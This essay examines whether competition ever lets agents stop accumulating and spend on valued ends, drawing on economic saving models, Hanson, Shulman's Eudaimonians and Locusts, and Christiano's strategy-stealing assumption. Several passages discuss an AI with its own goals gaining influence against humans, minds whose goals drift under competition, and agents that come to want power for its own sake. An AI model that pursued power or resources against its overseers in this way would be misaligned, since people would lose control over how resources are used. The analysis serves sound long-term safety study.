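# Whether competition ever ends so that accumulated resources get spent on valued ends

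## The question and the two answers to it

Agents that save and invest tend to outgrow agents that don't. Economists, philosophers and writers on space settlement disagree about where this leads in the very long run. Some conclude that agents facing competition can never stop accumulating and spend their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as comfort, art, knowledge or happy lives. Others think that agents must eventually run out of things to accumulate, and that even the most single-minded accumulators will then spend. An agent here can be a person, a family, a firm, a state, a civilization or a machine with goals of its own.

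Suppose two owners each start with a fortune of 100 and earn 5 percent a year on it. One reinvests the whole yield. The other spends two fifths of the yield and reinvests the rest, so her fortune grows at 3 percent a year. After a century the saver has about 13,150 and the spender about 1,920. The spender has nineteen times her starting fortune and has enjoyed a hundred years of spending. But her share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 13 percent, and after another century it is about 2 percent. Whether she should mind this decline depends on what the saver can do with the other 98 percent.

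Spending, which economists call consumption, means using up resources on what an agent values for its own sake. Investment means using resources to control more of them later, and it includes research, exploration and arms as well as factories. Whether a use is spending or investment depends on its purpose. Using a computer to design missiles is investment, while using it to run a mind that enjoys its life is spending. An agent's share is the fraction of all controlled resources that it holds. An expander is an agent that puts nearly everything into gaining more resources, for whatever reason. The saver in the example is an expander whether she loves accumulation for itself or plans to build a cathedral.

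The return, written r, is what a unit of investment earns per year, here 5 percent. The growth rate, g, is how fast the total stock of resources grows. In the example, g is 4 percent in the first year, halfway between the two owners' rates, and about 4.7 percent after a century, because by then the saver owns most of the stock. The discount rate describes an agent's preferences. It is the yearly rate at which the agent gives less weight to later benefits, so an agent with a discount rate of 3 percent is indifferent between 100 units of enjoyment now and 103 next year. Patient agents have low discount rates and keep saving at returns too low for an impatient agent to save.

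The frontier consists of unclaimed resources that someone can still reach. An uninhabited island was a frontier for the first sailors who could land on it. In writings on the far future, the frontier is mostly other stars and galaxies.

### The treadmill argument

The pessimistic answer holds that spending always costs share while rivals keep investing, so that competition never lets anyone spend. It has four premises.

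1. An agent that spends part of its resources grows more slowly than an equally capable rival that invests everything.
2. Some rival of that kind exists or will arise, and nobody is strong enough to stop it.
3. Share brings power. An agent whose share has shrunk far enough loses its say over what happens, because rivals take what it holds or occupy everything new.
4. The rivalry has no last round, so there is never a date at which an agent can spend without falling behind.

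It follows that agents either postpone spending forever or are replaced by agents that do. This can happen even if no agent is greedy or likes the result. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi's paper on futures that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen, gives the rise of farming as a possible historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, and the larger populations tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

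The economist Robin Hanson applies the argument to space colonization in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which imagines a wave of colonists racing outward from Earth for hundreds of thousands of years, with technology that no longer improves much. Colonists at the leading edge devote few resources to luxuries, because any who did have fallen behind. Yet Hanson's claim is narrower than the four premises above. He gives only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He also assumes that a settled star system costs much less to defend than to capture, and he allows that settled descendants elsewhere may indulge themselves. In this model, a colonist who stops to enjoy life loses the next star but keeps the present one, which supports premise 3 for new territory but undercuts it for territory already settled.

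Assadi lists three things that would end the pressure to keep competing: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. A world government or a binding agreement would falsify premise 2 by stopping the rival that invests everything. A defensive advantage would leave such a rival free to grow, but it would falsify the part of premise 3 about taking what others hold. Assadi argues that one would need to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist to dismiss an unchosen future, and he declines to give a probability.

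### The case that expanders will spend

The opposing claim is mostly about timing. It also takes four premises.

1. The resources anyone can reach are finite, and so is the stock of useful inventions, so growth in the total must stop and the return on further investment must fall towards nothing.
2. Until then, an agent that wants something other than expansion can invest as hard as any expander, and so arrive at the end with its share intact.
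3. Holding resources costs much less than the resources are worth, so that defence leaves a large remainder.
4. Agents invest for the sake of what investment brings later. Once it brings nothing, spending is the best use left.

On this view, the saver with 13,150 has postponed her cathedral and will build it when there is nothing left to buy. A civilization could likewise expand at nearly full speed and turn to making good lives only after it had claimed the most distant galaxies it could reach.

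Premise 4 has an obvious exception. In a July 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants paperclips stops expanding at some point in order to make them, but a locust has no further purpose, so it would have no reason to turn to anything an outsider would recognise as enjoyment once growth ends. It might also burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. How much this exception matters depends on how many agents are like that and how far their recklessness helps them win. Carlsmith treats locusts as a clear illustration and leaves open how realistic they are.

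In both arguments, the spender in the example loses share because of compounding. The arguments conflict less than they seem to about whether the process ends, because the optimist claims that *growth* ends, while the treadmill argument requires only that *rivalry* continues. These claims could both be true, in which case the end of growth would not be enough to establish the optimist's conclusion, which would also depend on premises 2 and 3.

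### Growth, rivalry and worth

Whether competition ever ends in worthwhile spending is three questions: whether growth in total resources ends, whether rivalry over shares ends, and whether the eventual winner spends on anything worth having. A yes to one doesn't settle the others, though people often run them together.

Competition can continue after growth ends. Assadi points out that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. He also argues that technology now changes what counts as efficient so quickly that competition has little time to weed out slightly inefficient institutions. If progress stalled, there would be enough time for competition to eliminate them. He therefore expects the end of growth to bring back the struggle for survival rather than the leisure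 that the optimist expected.

Rivalry can also end while growth continues. Hanson considers an extreme case in which a strong and stable central government keeps every colonist close to one standard personality for a million years. If the standard colonist wanted slow expansion, expansion would be slow. Unclaimed stars would remain and the total would still grow, but no colonist would lose its place by pausing. (Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy.) Such a government might spend early, or it might keep reinvesting, since a high return is a reason to wait even without rivals.

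Under either answer, the outcome could have no value. Competition may change what the competitors want before it ends, and Assadi argues that any future someone later chooses will then reflect those altered values. He cites an extreme case from Bostrom, in which digital minds that compete for work might lose the capacity for conscious experience if it didn't help them do the work. Their descendants could win, stop competing and spend everything they own without anyone being there to enjoy it.

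Even without such a drift, resources could be spent on something of little value. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's series on how good the future might be, claims that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value that people could achieve, unless they make serious and coordinated efforts towards the best outcomes. The essay argues that a mostly great future is not therefore very unlikely. Very few arrangements of metal fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to make things fly. The comparison applies only if someone with a large enough share of resources is trying to bring about a great future. Carlsmith, on the other hand, points out that even a world of locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence, so it would contain plenty of consciousness if any sufficiently capable mind is conscious. He considers this an open question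 and still thinks unconstrained competition could be "really, really bad".

The present day is the clearest example of worthwhile spending with neither of the other two endings in sight. Economies are growing and firms and states compete, yet people in rich countries live far above subsistence and spend heavily on what they enjoy. Countries also keep up practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi's example, which he admits is contentious, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels although nuclear power is generally safer. This refutes the treadmill argument if it is read as a claim about every moment of history, but its defenders mean that the present is an interlude. The disagreement is over how long such an interlude can last and whether anything worth having can outlive it.

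### Who argues about it, and where machines come in

Economists were the first to reach the question, through their work on saving. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that in the long run patient households would own all the capital and impatient ones none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) confirmed this in a model of an economy with finitely many households that cannot borrow, where the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. This result does not prove the treadmill argument, because capital in their model approaches a steady level, so in the long run the patient household consumes its income instead of adding to its capital. The concentration also depends on the model's assumptions. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new people keep entering the economy with no initial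 wealth, and less patient agents can then keep some capital in the long run.

Writers on space settlement reached the question through a different puzzle, why we see no aliens. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what sort of colonist would dominate an expanding frontier if the first to arrive at each star kept it. Longtermist philosophers, who hold that effects on the very distant future matter greatly in moral terms, took up the question because the answer affects how good that future is likely to be. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, has argued that selection favours patience, and so favours people who care about the long run. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his argument, splits it into three premises, disputes all three, and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

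In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, until wars or spendthrift heirs reverse it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this is probably wrong about the past, because capital needs labour. When there are too few workers to use all the hammers, hammers lose value and labour gains it. Machines that could do all the work would remove this check on inequality. In a note on the essay, Patel says that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Patel's later interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas has a chapter on a financial version of the locust problem, in which some humans or AIs value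 accumulating wealth for its own sake.

Human fortunes and projects pass to heirs who want other things, and machines might also solve this problem. Assadi argues that an AI able to do almost all human work could avoid it. Such an AI need not age or die, and it could copy itself. Error correction could protect a detailed record of its goals, and if the goals drifted anyway, someone could restore an earlier version. It could therefore carry out a plan to invest for a million years and then spend, which no human dynasty has come close to doing. Machines could also, in principle, do all the competing on behalf of human purposes, because, as Carlsmith points out, labour is separate from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard's work serves the parents' concern.

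The same abilities could also make goals less stable. Minds that are easy to copy and edit can also evolve quickly, and Assadi expects that in uncontrolled competition they might lose goals and traits that no longer help them. Carlsmith describes a steady pressure in the same direction, since an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that wants it only as a means. Agents would therefore have to work against that pressure to keep their goals stable, which takes resources that a less careful rival can invest.

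## Why spending costs an agent its share

The first premise of the treadmill argument is arithmetic. Suppose an agent with wealth W earns the return r and spends a fraction s of its wealth each year. It reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows at r − s a year. With continuous compounding, after t years it has

W(t) = W(0) × e^((r − s)t)

where e is the constant 2.718.

If two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return r, but one spends an additional 1 percent of its wealth each year, the ratio of the spender's wealth to the saver's after t years is e^(−0.01t). The starting wealth and r cancel. After 100 years the ratio is e^(−1), or 0.368, so the spender has 0.368 / 1.368, or about 27 percent, of their combined wealth. After 500 years the ratio is e^(−5), or 0.0067, and the spender's share is about 0.7 percent.

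Because r cancels, fast growth does not protect the spender's share, but it does make the spender rich. If r is 5 percent and the saver spends nothing, the spender's wealth grows at 4 percent and after 500 years is about 485 million times its starting value. The spender then spends nearly five million times its original wealth every year, but owns less than a hundredth of the total.

A higher return can make up for spending. An agent that earns 6 percent where its rival earns 5 can spend 1 percent more of its wealth each year and keep pace. The loss also depends on how long the extra spending lasts. If the spender in the example spends no more than the saver after the first 100 years, its share stays at 27 percent permanently. A one-time expense reduces an agent's share once, and the agent loses nearly all of its share only if it keeps outspending equally capable rivals.

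### What an agent can spend and still keep its place

Suppose the agent wants to hold its share and asks how much it can afford. Its capital income is rW. If it spends a fraction x of that income and reinvests the rest, its capital grows at (1 − x)r. If its rivals' capital grows at g, it keeps its share when (1 − x)r = g, which gives

x = 1 − g/r.

If r is 5 percent, an agent can keep its share while spending 20 percent of its capital income when g is 4 percent, 80 percent when g is 1 percent, and all of it when g is zero. Each year it can spend a fraction r − g of its wealth, which is 1, 4 and 5 percent in the three cases.

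Rivals partly determine g. If they also earn 5 percent and reinvest all of it, g equals r and the allowance is zero, which is the strict form of the treadmill. g falls below r if rivals spend some of their income or can't turn it into more capital. If rivals never choose to spend, only the second condition can leave an allowance.

An island covered with orchards shows how this could happen. Each year the trees yield fruit worth 5 percent of their value, after the cost of replanting. There is no land left for more trees, so further planting earns nothing, and no owner can expand, however determined. The r in the formula is the yield on what an agent already holds, which can stay positive even when one more unit of investment would earn zero. Any owner on the island can therefore eat the entire crop every year without losing share to the others.

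### Patient households and the ownership of capital

So far the spending rates have been assumed without explanation. Economists usually derive them from patience. A household increases its spending over time if the return on its savings exceeds its discount rate, and cuts it if the return is lower. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out where this leads when families live forever and differ in their discount rates. He assumed that some finite income gives a family all the enjoyment it can have, which he called bliss, and that nobody can survive below some minimum income. At any steady interest rate, families whose discount rates are below it keep raising their spending until they reach bliss, while those whose rates are above it keep cutting theirs until they reach the minimum. Society ends up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident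 at the subsistence level".

The assumption that families live for ever matters a great deal. Earlier in the same paper, Ramsey considered people who take no interest in their heirs. The patient ones save while they are young and spend all their savings before they die. Since everyone starts working life with nothing, no family grows ever richer relative to the others, and each class of people holds a constant amount of capital.

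Ramsey's remark describes a steady state. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) later supplied the proof and, as Mitra and Sorger explain, added the rule that no household can borrow. Under that rule, the model has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes its wages. Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 2 percent and the next a rate of 3 percent. While capital earns 2.5 percent, the first tends to accumulate it and the second to run it down. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so accumulation pushes the return down. Accumulation stops when the return reaches 2 percent, because at that point the most patient household no longer gains by adding capital, and no other household wants to hold any.

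Mitra and Sorger prove that an economy reaches this point when time runs continuously, but they also list counterexamples from models in which time moves in separate periods. In one, the impatient households' capital does not approach zero. In another, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. The ban on borrowing also protects the impatient households. In a model by Bewley (1982) without that ban, all households except the most patient consume nothing after some finite time.

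When capital is steady, g is zero, so the patient household can consume all its capital income, as it does in Mitra and Sorger's model, without losing share. Together, households consume everything that isn't needed to replace worn-out capital. Selection has determined which households spend the most, but hasn't stopped any of them from spending.

In the model, a more patient winner leaves more to spend, the opposite of what one would expect from the treadmill argument. If the most patient household had a discount rate of 1 percent instead of 2, it would keep accumulating capital until the return fell to 1 percent. The larger capital stock would produce more output after upkeep and raise wages, including those of households that own nothing.

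The model does so partly by assuming that every household saves in order to consume later. A household that cared only about owning capital would keep saving past this point, at least until the return hit zero, and we can't infer how common such households will be from a theorem about households that like consumption.

### Losing share by being wrong

Agents also lose share by investing badly. According to Hanson's summary in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) of a paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992), this kind of selection favours investors who are maximally patient, whose beliefs are as close to the truth as any rival's, and who value wealth logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same to them.

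A small example shows how patience trades off against accuracy. Each year has a 60 percent chance of being wet and is otherwise dry. Two investors spend the same fraction of their wealth and divide the rest between a claim that pays in wet years and one that pays in dry years, in proportion to the odds they believe. The first knows the true odds and splits its money 60/40, while the second thinks the odds are even and splits its money 50/50. The first investor's wealth relative to the second's is therefore multiplied by 60/50, or 1.2, in a wet year and by 40/50, or 0.8, in a dry year. Its average logarithmic gain relative to the second is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020 per year.

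The mistaken investor therefore loses share as fast as if it spent an extra 2 percent of its wealth every year. The better-informed investor could spend 1 percent more of its wealth each year than its rival does and still end up with almost all the wealth.

The 0.020 is the relative entropy of the mistaken belief, a standard measure of how far a set of odds lies from the true odds. An agent loses its share in the long run if its discount rate plus the relative entropy of its beliefs is higher than a rival's total. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) showed that discount rates and beliefs also determine which agents survive when agents choose how much to save, provided that total output stays within bounds and agents can trade claims on every possible event. Attitudes to risk then make no difference. Blume and Easley found that the rule can fail when agents cannot trade claims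 on some events.

Agents in these later models trade a supply of goods and consume all of it as it arrives, whoever holds the claims. So competition can drive out a spender without changing total spending. The treadmill argument also requires that the survivors don't want to spend, and neither set of theorems proves this.

### Whether selection makes people more patient

In the models above, wealth moves between agents whose preferences never change. Selection might also make people more patient, if patient people leave more descendants and those descendants tend to be patient too. Biologists and economists have tried to work out the resulting discount rate, and their answers depend heavily on how faithfully parents pass patience on to their children.

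In the simplest case, selection favours a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the rate of population growth. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) derives this for a creature that divides a fixed supply of resources between breeding now and breeding later, and whose offspring copy its choice exactly. Selection for growth can favour breeding early because the creature may die before it can breed later, and because in a growing population a child born now can have children of its own by the time a later child would arrive. Human numbers barely grew over most of the species' history, and plausible death rates for hunter-gatherers run from 1 percent a year at age 10 to 4 percent at age 60. Robson and colleagues note that people seem to discount the future more heavily than these figures imply.

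In Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart's (1990) model of saving across generations, a dynasty's numbers grow faster the more its members consume, as Stefanski and Trew (2023) note in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*. Selection therefore favours the dynasty that saves at the golden-rule rate, which gives the highest sustainable consumption per head. Its members discount the future at the long-run growth rate of the population. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to put that growth rate between zero and a few percent a year. He adds that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. In the model, preferences pass down the dynasty without the mixing that sexual reproduction brings.

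At the golden rule, the return on capital r equals the growth rate g, so the share formula gives an allowance of zero. The dynasty reinvests all its capital income and lives on its wages, yet it consumes as much as any dynasty permanently could. It can live comfortably only because it has income from something other than capital. But this consumption is not quite spending on valued ends, because food that turns into more descendants is closer to an investment, and selection doesn't favour a dynasty that spends the same resources on music.

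Sexual reproduction changes the answer, because a gene in a parent has only a one-half chance of being in a given child. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who can give up something now so that her daughter will receive a benefit one generation later, when the daughter is as old and as wealthy as the mother is now. The exchange is selectively neutral only if the daughter gains twice what the mother gives up, so benefits must double over a generation of T years. If the population is not growing, the interest rate is ln 2 / T. With T at 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, this comes to 2.4 percent a year.

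Rogers thinks this agrees reasonably well with long-run real interest rates. He also finds that young adults should be much less patient about short delays. A 20-year-old woman should value a survival benefit that she will receive at 40 at about 53 percent of its face value, a discount rate of 3.2 percent a year. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should discount at about 2 percent.

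The figure of 2 percent is neat but doesn't look secure. A mother aged 30 could make the same kind of investment for her newborn, with the benefit due in 30 years, and the same reasoning would give her a lower rate than a mother of 25. Robson and colleagues object that both rates can't be right at once. In their own model, sex may well make people more patient, since each parent puts more into its own survival and less into its offspring's, and those more likely to be alive later have more reason to wait.

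If the halving does matter, agents that copy their values exactly would escape it, as Hanson argued in 1997. He expects the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win as people get better at passing on information by means other than sexual reproduction, and this suggests a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians".

Stefanski and Trew use historical interest rates to test for selection. The global real interest rate fell from 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today. They start from the standard equation, in which the interest rate equals the growth rate of consumption plus the discount rate. Consumption growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, so it can't explain the fall. They conclude that the discount rate must have fallen, meaning that people became more patient.

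In their model, parents divide their income between consumption, raising children and leaving capital to each child. More patient parents put more into children and capital. Children inherit their parents' patience perfectly, and in each 25-year generation a dynasty's numbers grow in proportion to its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next generation's welfare. A dynasty with a factor of 0.22 therefore gains 10 percent per generation on one with a factor of 0.20. Their annual discount rates differ only slightly, at about 6.1 and 6.4 percent, but over 700 years the first dynasty's size relative to the second grows about 14-fold. The least patient families borrow from the others to consume more, and they have fewer children.

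Stefanski and Trew took the spread of patience in the modern population from experiments and surveys and ran the model back to 1300. In the model, the interest rate falls by nine percentage points, compared with nearly eleven in the data. Including economic growth reduces the fall to a little over six points, and adding rising life expectancy brings it to eight. If everyone is equally patient, the rate falls by less than two points, or rises by more than two when growth is included. Depending on the version and the measure, selection accounts for between 53 and 116 percent of the historical decline.

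That is an impressive fit for a simple model, but nobody measured how patient people were in 1300. The medieval distribution is inferred from the model, and a different explanation of why rates fell would imply a different distribution. The direct evidence that patient people have more children is also thin. Stefanski and Trew found a positive relationship in German survey data, but the respondents rated their own patience. Perfect inheritance matters less than one might expect. If children deviate at random in both directions, selection speeds up, because the occasional very patient child starts a fast-growing family line. Selection would slow down if children fell back strongly towards the average, but there is too little evidence to say how strongly they do.

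If this account is right, the spending allowance has shrunk as interest rates have fallen. An agent can spend a fraction r − g of its wealth each year and keep its share. In the equation that Stefanski and Trew start from, r − g equals the population's discount rate, which measures its impatience. When rivals grow more patient, an agent whose own patience doesn't change will therefore lose share if it keeps spending at its old rate.

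All of these models assume that property is safe. One agent's investment adds to what the world produces and takes nothing from anyone else, so a spender with a shrinking share can still grow richer every year. Investment in arms or conquest can take resources from others, and the formula has no term for what a rival takes or for the resources spent on stopping it. On the island with no room for another tree, a planter could still use his spare fruit to feed men who will seize his neighbour's orchard.

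## Copying the expanders and spending later

An agent that doesn't want to lose share to an expander can copy it. If one planter on the crowded island starts feeding soldiers with his spare fruit, the others can feed soldiers too, and go back to eating their fruit once there is nothing left to win. The optimistic answer depends on this plan, which works only if the copying succeeds for as long as expansion lasts and the agent still wants to spend afterward.

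### Why selection might favour patience

Paul Christiano made the general argument in 2013, against the view that competition breeds selfishness. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to begin by making people happy while the second took everything. Instead, it would gather resources too, or join with others to stop its rival, and make people happy later. Since both agents need to survive, grow and defend themselves, there is no reason to expect natural selection to favor the selfish one.

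Selection favours agents that care about the distant future. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, as in the models of saving. People who want to influence later generations may have more children, and people who care how their country will be governed in a century will use their political influence on that instead of on this year's disputes. Christiano therefore expects influence in a thousand years to belong to those who already cared about what would happen then.

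Evolution hasn't worked like this so far, and he gives two reasons. Animals don't choose their actions by reasoning backwards from a distant goal. A fox doesn't raise cubs as one step in a plan, so it needed direct urges to eat and breed. Organizations seem to have a similar limitation, in that those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means without compromising their values.

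His other reason is that reproduction copies values badly. Parents can't determine what their children will care about. A foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff, and its values slowly drift back towards those of the people it can hire. Machines that could plan from a goal and pass it on exactly would remove both obstacles.

But patience doesn't guarantee good values. A locust and a man who wants his statue in every galaxy are both as patient as a philanthropist with equally distant aims. To conclude that patience leads to a good future, Christiano must also guess that people's long-term preferences resemble the moral views they profess. He thought a mixture of those preferences might be ten times worse than his own values but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

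### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, applied the plan to a race to colonize space. He imagined two advanced civilizations that begin colonizing at about the same time, close together in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even misery. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, little could be done about the loss. But if the two sides split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as a universe belonging entirely to the Eudaimonians.

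Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts if they put off making good lives until expansion was over. Both sides would use von Neumann probes, machines that land in a new system, build more probes and send them on. A Eudaimonian probe would differ from a Locust probe only in carrying an instruction about what to do after expansion.

He estimated how much the instruction would slow the Eudaimonians. A probe needs an artificial intelligence, astronomical records and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might therefore add one part in a billion to the probe's stored data. Data storage might be a tiny part of the probe's mass compared with its engines, factories and protection against impacts. The instruction might then slow the Eudaimonians by only one part in a trillion,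 so they would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light years while the Locusts travelled 10 billion.

The gap is a hundredth of a light year, which light crosses in less than four days. Shulman expected chance to matter much more than this gap, since stars are unevenly spaced and meteorites and supernovae would delay some probes and not others. His figures are illustrative and aren't based on a probe design. They also leave out the resources needed to make sure the instruction still works on arrival.

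Shulman pointed out that the argument would fail in an endless universe. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light years apart, so that each has a head start of 10 light years on its own side. A handicap of one part in a trillion would erase that head start after 10 trillion light years, a thousand times the distance in his example. After a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind. The Locusts would have surrounded them and taken virtually everything, though the Eudaimonians might keep a sphere billions of light years across. In the actual universe, cosmic expansion puts galaxies more than some billions of light years away out of reach, so the race ends long before such a small handicap could decide it.

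Copying the Locusts also means copying some of their waste. Locust machines left behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a minute chance of catching up with it. Where such efforts noticeably sped up expansion, the Eudaimonians would do the same at first, because more territory would mean more good lives later. As the universe filled up, the gains would shrink, and the Eudaimonians could stop well before the last systems were settled. People disagree about how many resources both sides would have used up by then.

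Hanson commented that the plan works for colonists who first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star system only once it is too far behind the frontier to make much difference there. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. That seems right about the probe, but Hanson's point still applies to whoever has to decide to write the instruction and hold to the plan until launch.

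Another commenter doubted that anyone would fund happiness billions of light years away when a plain replicator is easier to build. Shulman answered that the first launches would take huge resources, and that few people would support a project to create Locusts. Probes with a purpose could offer their backers defence, scientific information and, from nearby stars, materials. The same commenter worried that the probes themselves might suffer, perhaps experiencing a loss of power as starvation. Shulman thought that the probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, and would devote few resources to minds compared with what would later go to good lives. The commenter conceded that they had probably been too pessimistic.

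Another reader found it bizarre to dictate values to beings who will live billions of years from now and will know better what they want. Shulman's plan can allow for this, because the probes could be designed to obey orders sent after them. The people at home could then keep thinking while the probes flew. But such probes might also obey forged orders.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In mathematics, "strategy-stealing" is a way of proving things about games. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself, because an extra mark never hurts.

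Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to a world in which an AI with its own goals controls 1 percent of resources and humans control the other 99. In that world, humans could expect to decide how 99 percent of the universe is used if, for every plan by which the AI might gain influence, a group of humans of similar size had a plan that gained about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can decide later how to use it. Humans don't have to observe the AI's plan, as long as they can find one that works as well.

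The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's 2017 paper *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and these actions and some unknown fact about the world determine each player's share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who does it.

Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the prize, given the other side's policy. The coalition divides itself into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and any players left over do as they like. Each group follows the opponents' policy. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the opponents, so the opponents expect at most 1/k of the prize. With 99 players against one, k is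 100, and the single opponent expects at most a hundredth.

The theorem gives a minority no comparable guarantee. Taylor constructs a symmetric game in which the players who choose the most popular of many options share the prize. The members of a majority can agree on a random option, while outsiders can only guess which one, so the majority takes nearly everything. A small group of would-be spenders among many expanders therefore has no guaranteed share, however well it plans. Even a majority can fall short of a proportional share. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can't secure more than half the prize.

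Real contests are also less symmetric than the game. Taylor notes that how an agent can gain resources depends on facts such as its location. To copy a rival, an agent would have to adapt the rival's plan to its own circumstances, and Taylor leaves open how to do this in general.

Ordinary spending is one of eleven ways Christiano lists in which the assumption could fail. Suppose an AI holds 1 percent of all resources and humans hold the other 99. If the AI puts everything into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of what they have, or 9.9 percent of the total, the AI's share of the resources competing for influence rises from 1 percent to about 9. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might win back by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time only if people don't keep drawing on the resources they have set aside.

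Several other failures come from what humans need or value. People who must stay alive to decide what they want are vulnerable to threats, such as an engineered plague, that would not harm a machine. Simple goals may also be easier to teach to an AI, persuade others to adopt, or build an alliance around. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a starting point for finding dangers. He adds that a majority can often stop a harmful minority instead of copying it.

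### Threats that a careful agent can't copy

In April 2026 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety and decision theory, objected that the assumption fails even for agents that care only about outcomes. His example has two players, A and B, at most one of whom can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and the defeat of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0.

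A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. Whoever presses the button has a 60 percent chance of winning, with a 40 percent chance that both lose. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

B will press if it gets the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to B, and passing is worth 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, if it passes. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

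Both players have the same button, so A could copy any move B makes. A gives way because it would much rather B win than both lose, while B doesn't care which happens. Nobody presses the button, so nothing is destroyed and better negotiation wouldn't help A. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this game because the total payoff is 3, 5 or 0, depending on who wins. Christiano had listed a similar case, in which 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it.

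How far this applies to the Eudaimonians depends on how bad they think a Locust victory would be. A surrenders only because it values B's victory at more than 1.8. If the Eudaimonians gave a Locust universe a value close to zero, their best choice would be to press and accept a 40 percent chance of ruin. Dai's game is therefore more threatening to a careful agent whose rival would do something tolerable with the universe.

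Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once people who care about long-run resources can build AIs that reliably share their goals, the contest is mostly unit-sum for them, with a few exceptions such as weapons that could destroy everything. He also thought strongly locust-like values were unlikely, which would make agreement easier. Dai answered that an easy agreement can still be unequal, as it is in his game. He also thinks a race for space would use up a large share of the resources at stake, while Greenblatt suspects the share would be small. Another participant noted that only about two of Christiano's eleven failures come from games that aren't unit-sum, so Dai's objection doesn't affect most of the list.

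Dai had suggested in the comments on Christiano's essay that the best way to gain resources might involve a great deal of suffering, or that a rival might deliberately choose a method that did, so that a decent agent couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure a rival could do this on purpose.

### Rivals that want the race itself

Greenblatt's hope for an agreement depends on rivals who would gain from it. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates contests that leave everyone worse off from contests in which one side's values give it an advantage. Two states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so a credible treaty helps both. A machine that wants paperclips would likewise agree not to burn galaxies for a little more speed, because it wants to turn them into paperclips. Locusts want the burning itself, so nobody can offer them anything for stopping. If burning galaxies brings speed,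 the Eudaimonians would have to burn them too or fall behind.

Less exotic values could also be a handicap. Carlsmith mentions agents that refuse to lie or steal, that reject a winning method because it causes suffering, or that stop to reflect while a rival acts. His remedy is to prevent locust-like agents from arising or growing strong, which might require limits on reproduction, military power or space settlement. He thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of such control, although he finds it frightening.

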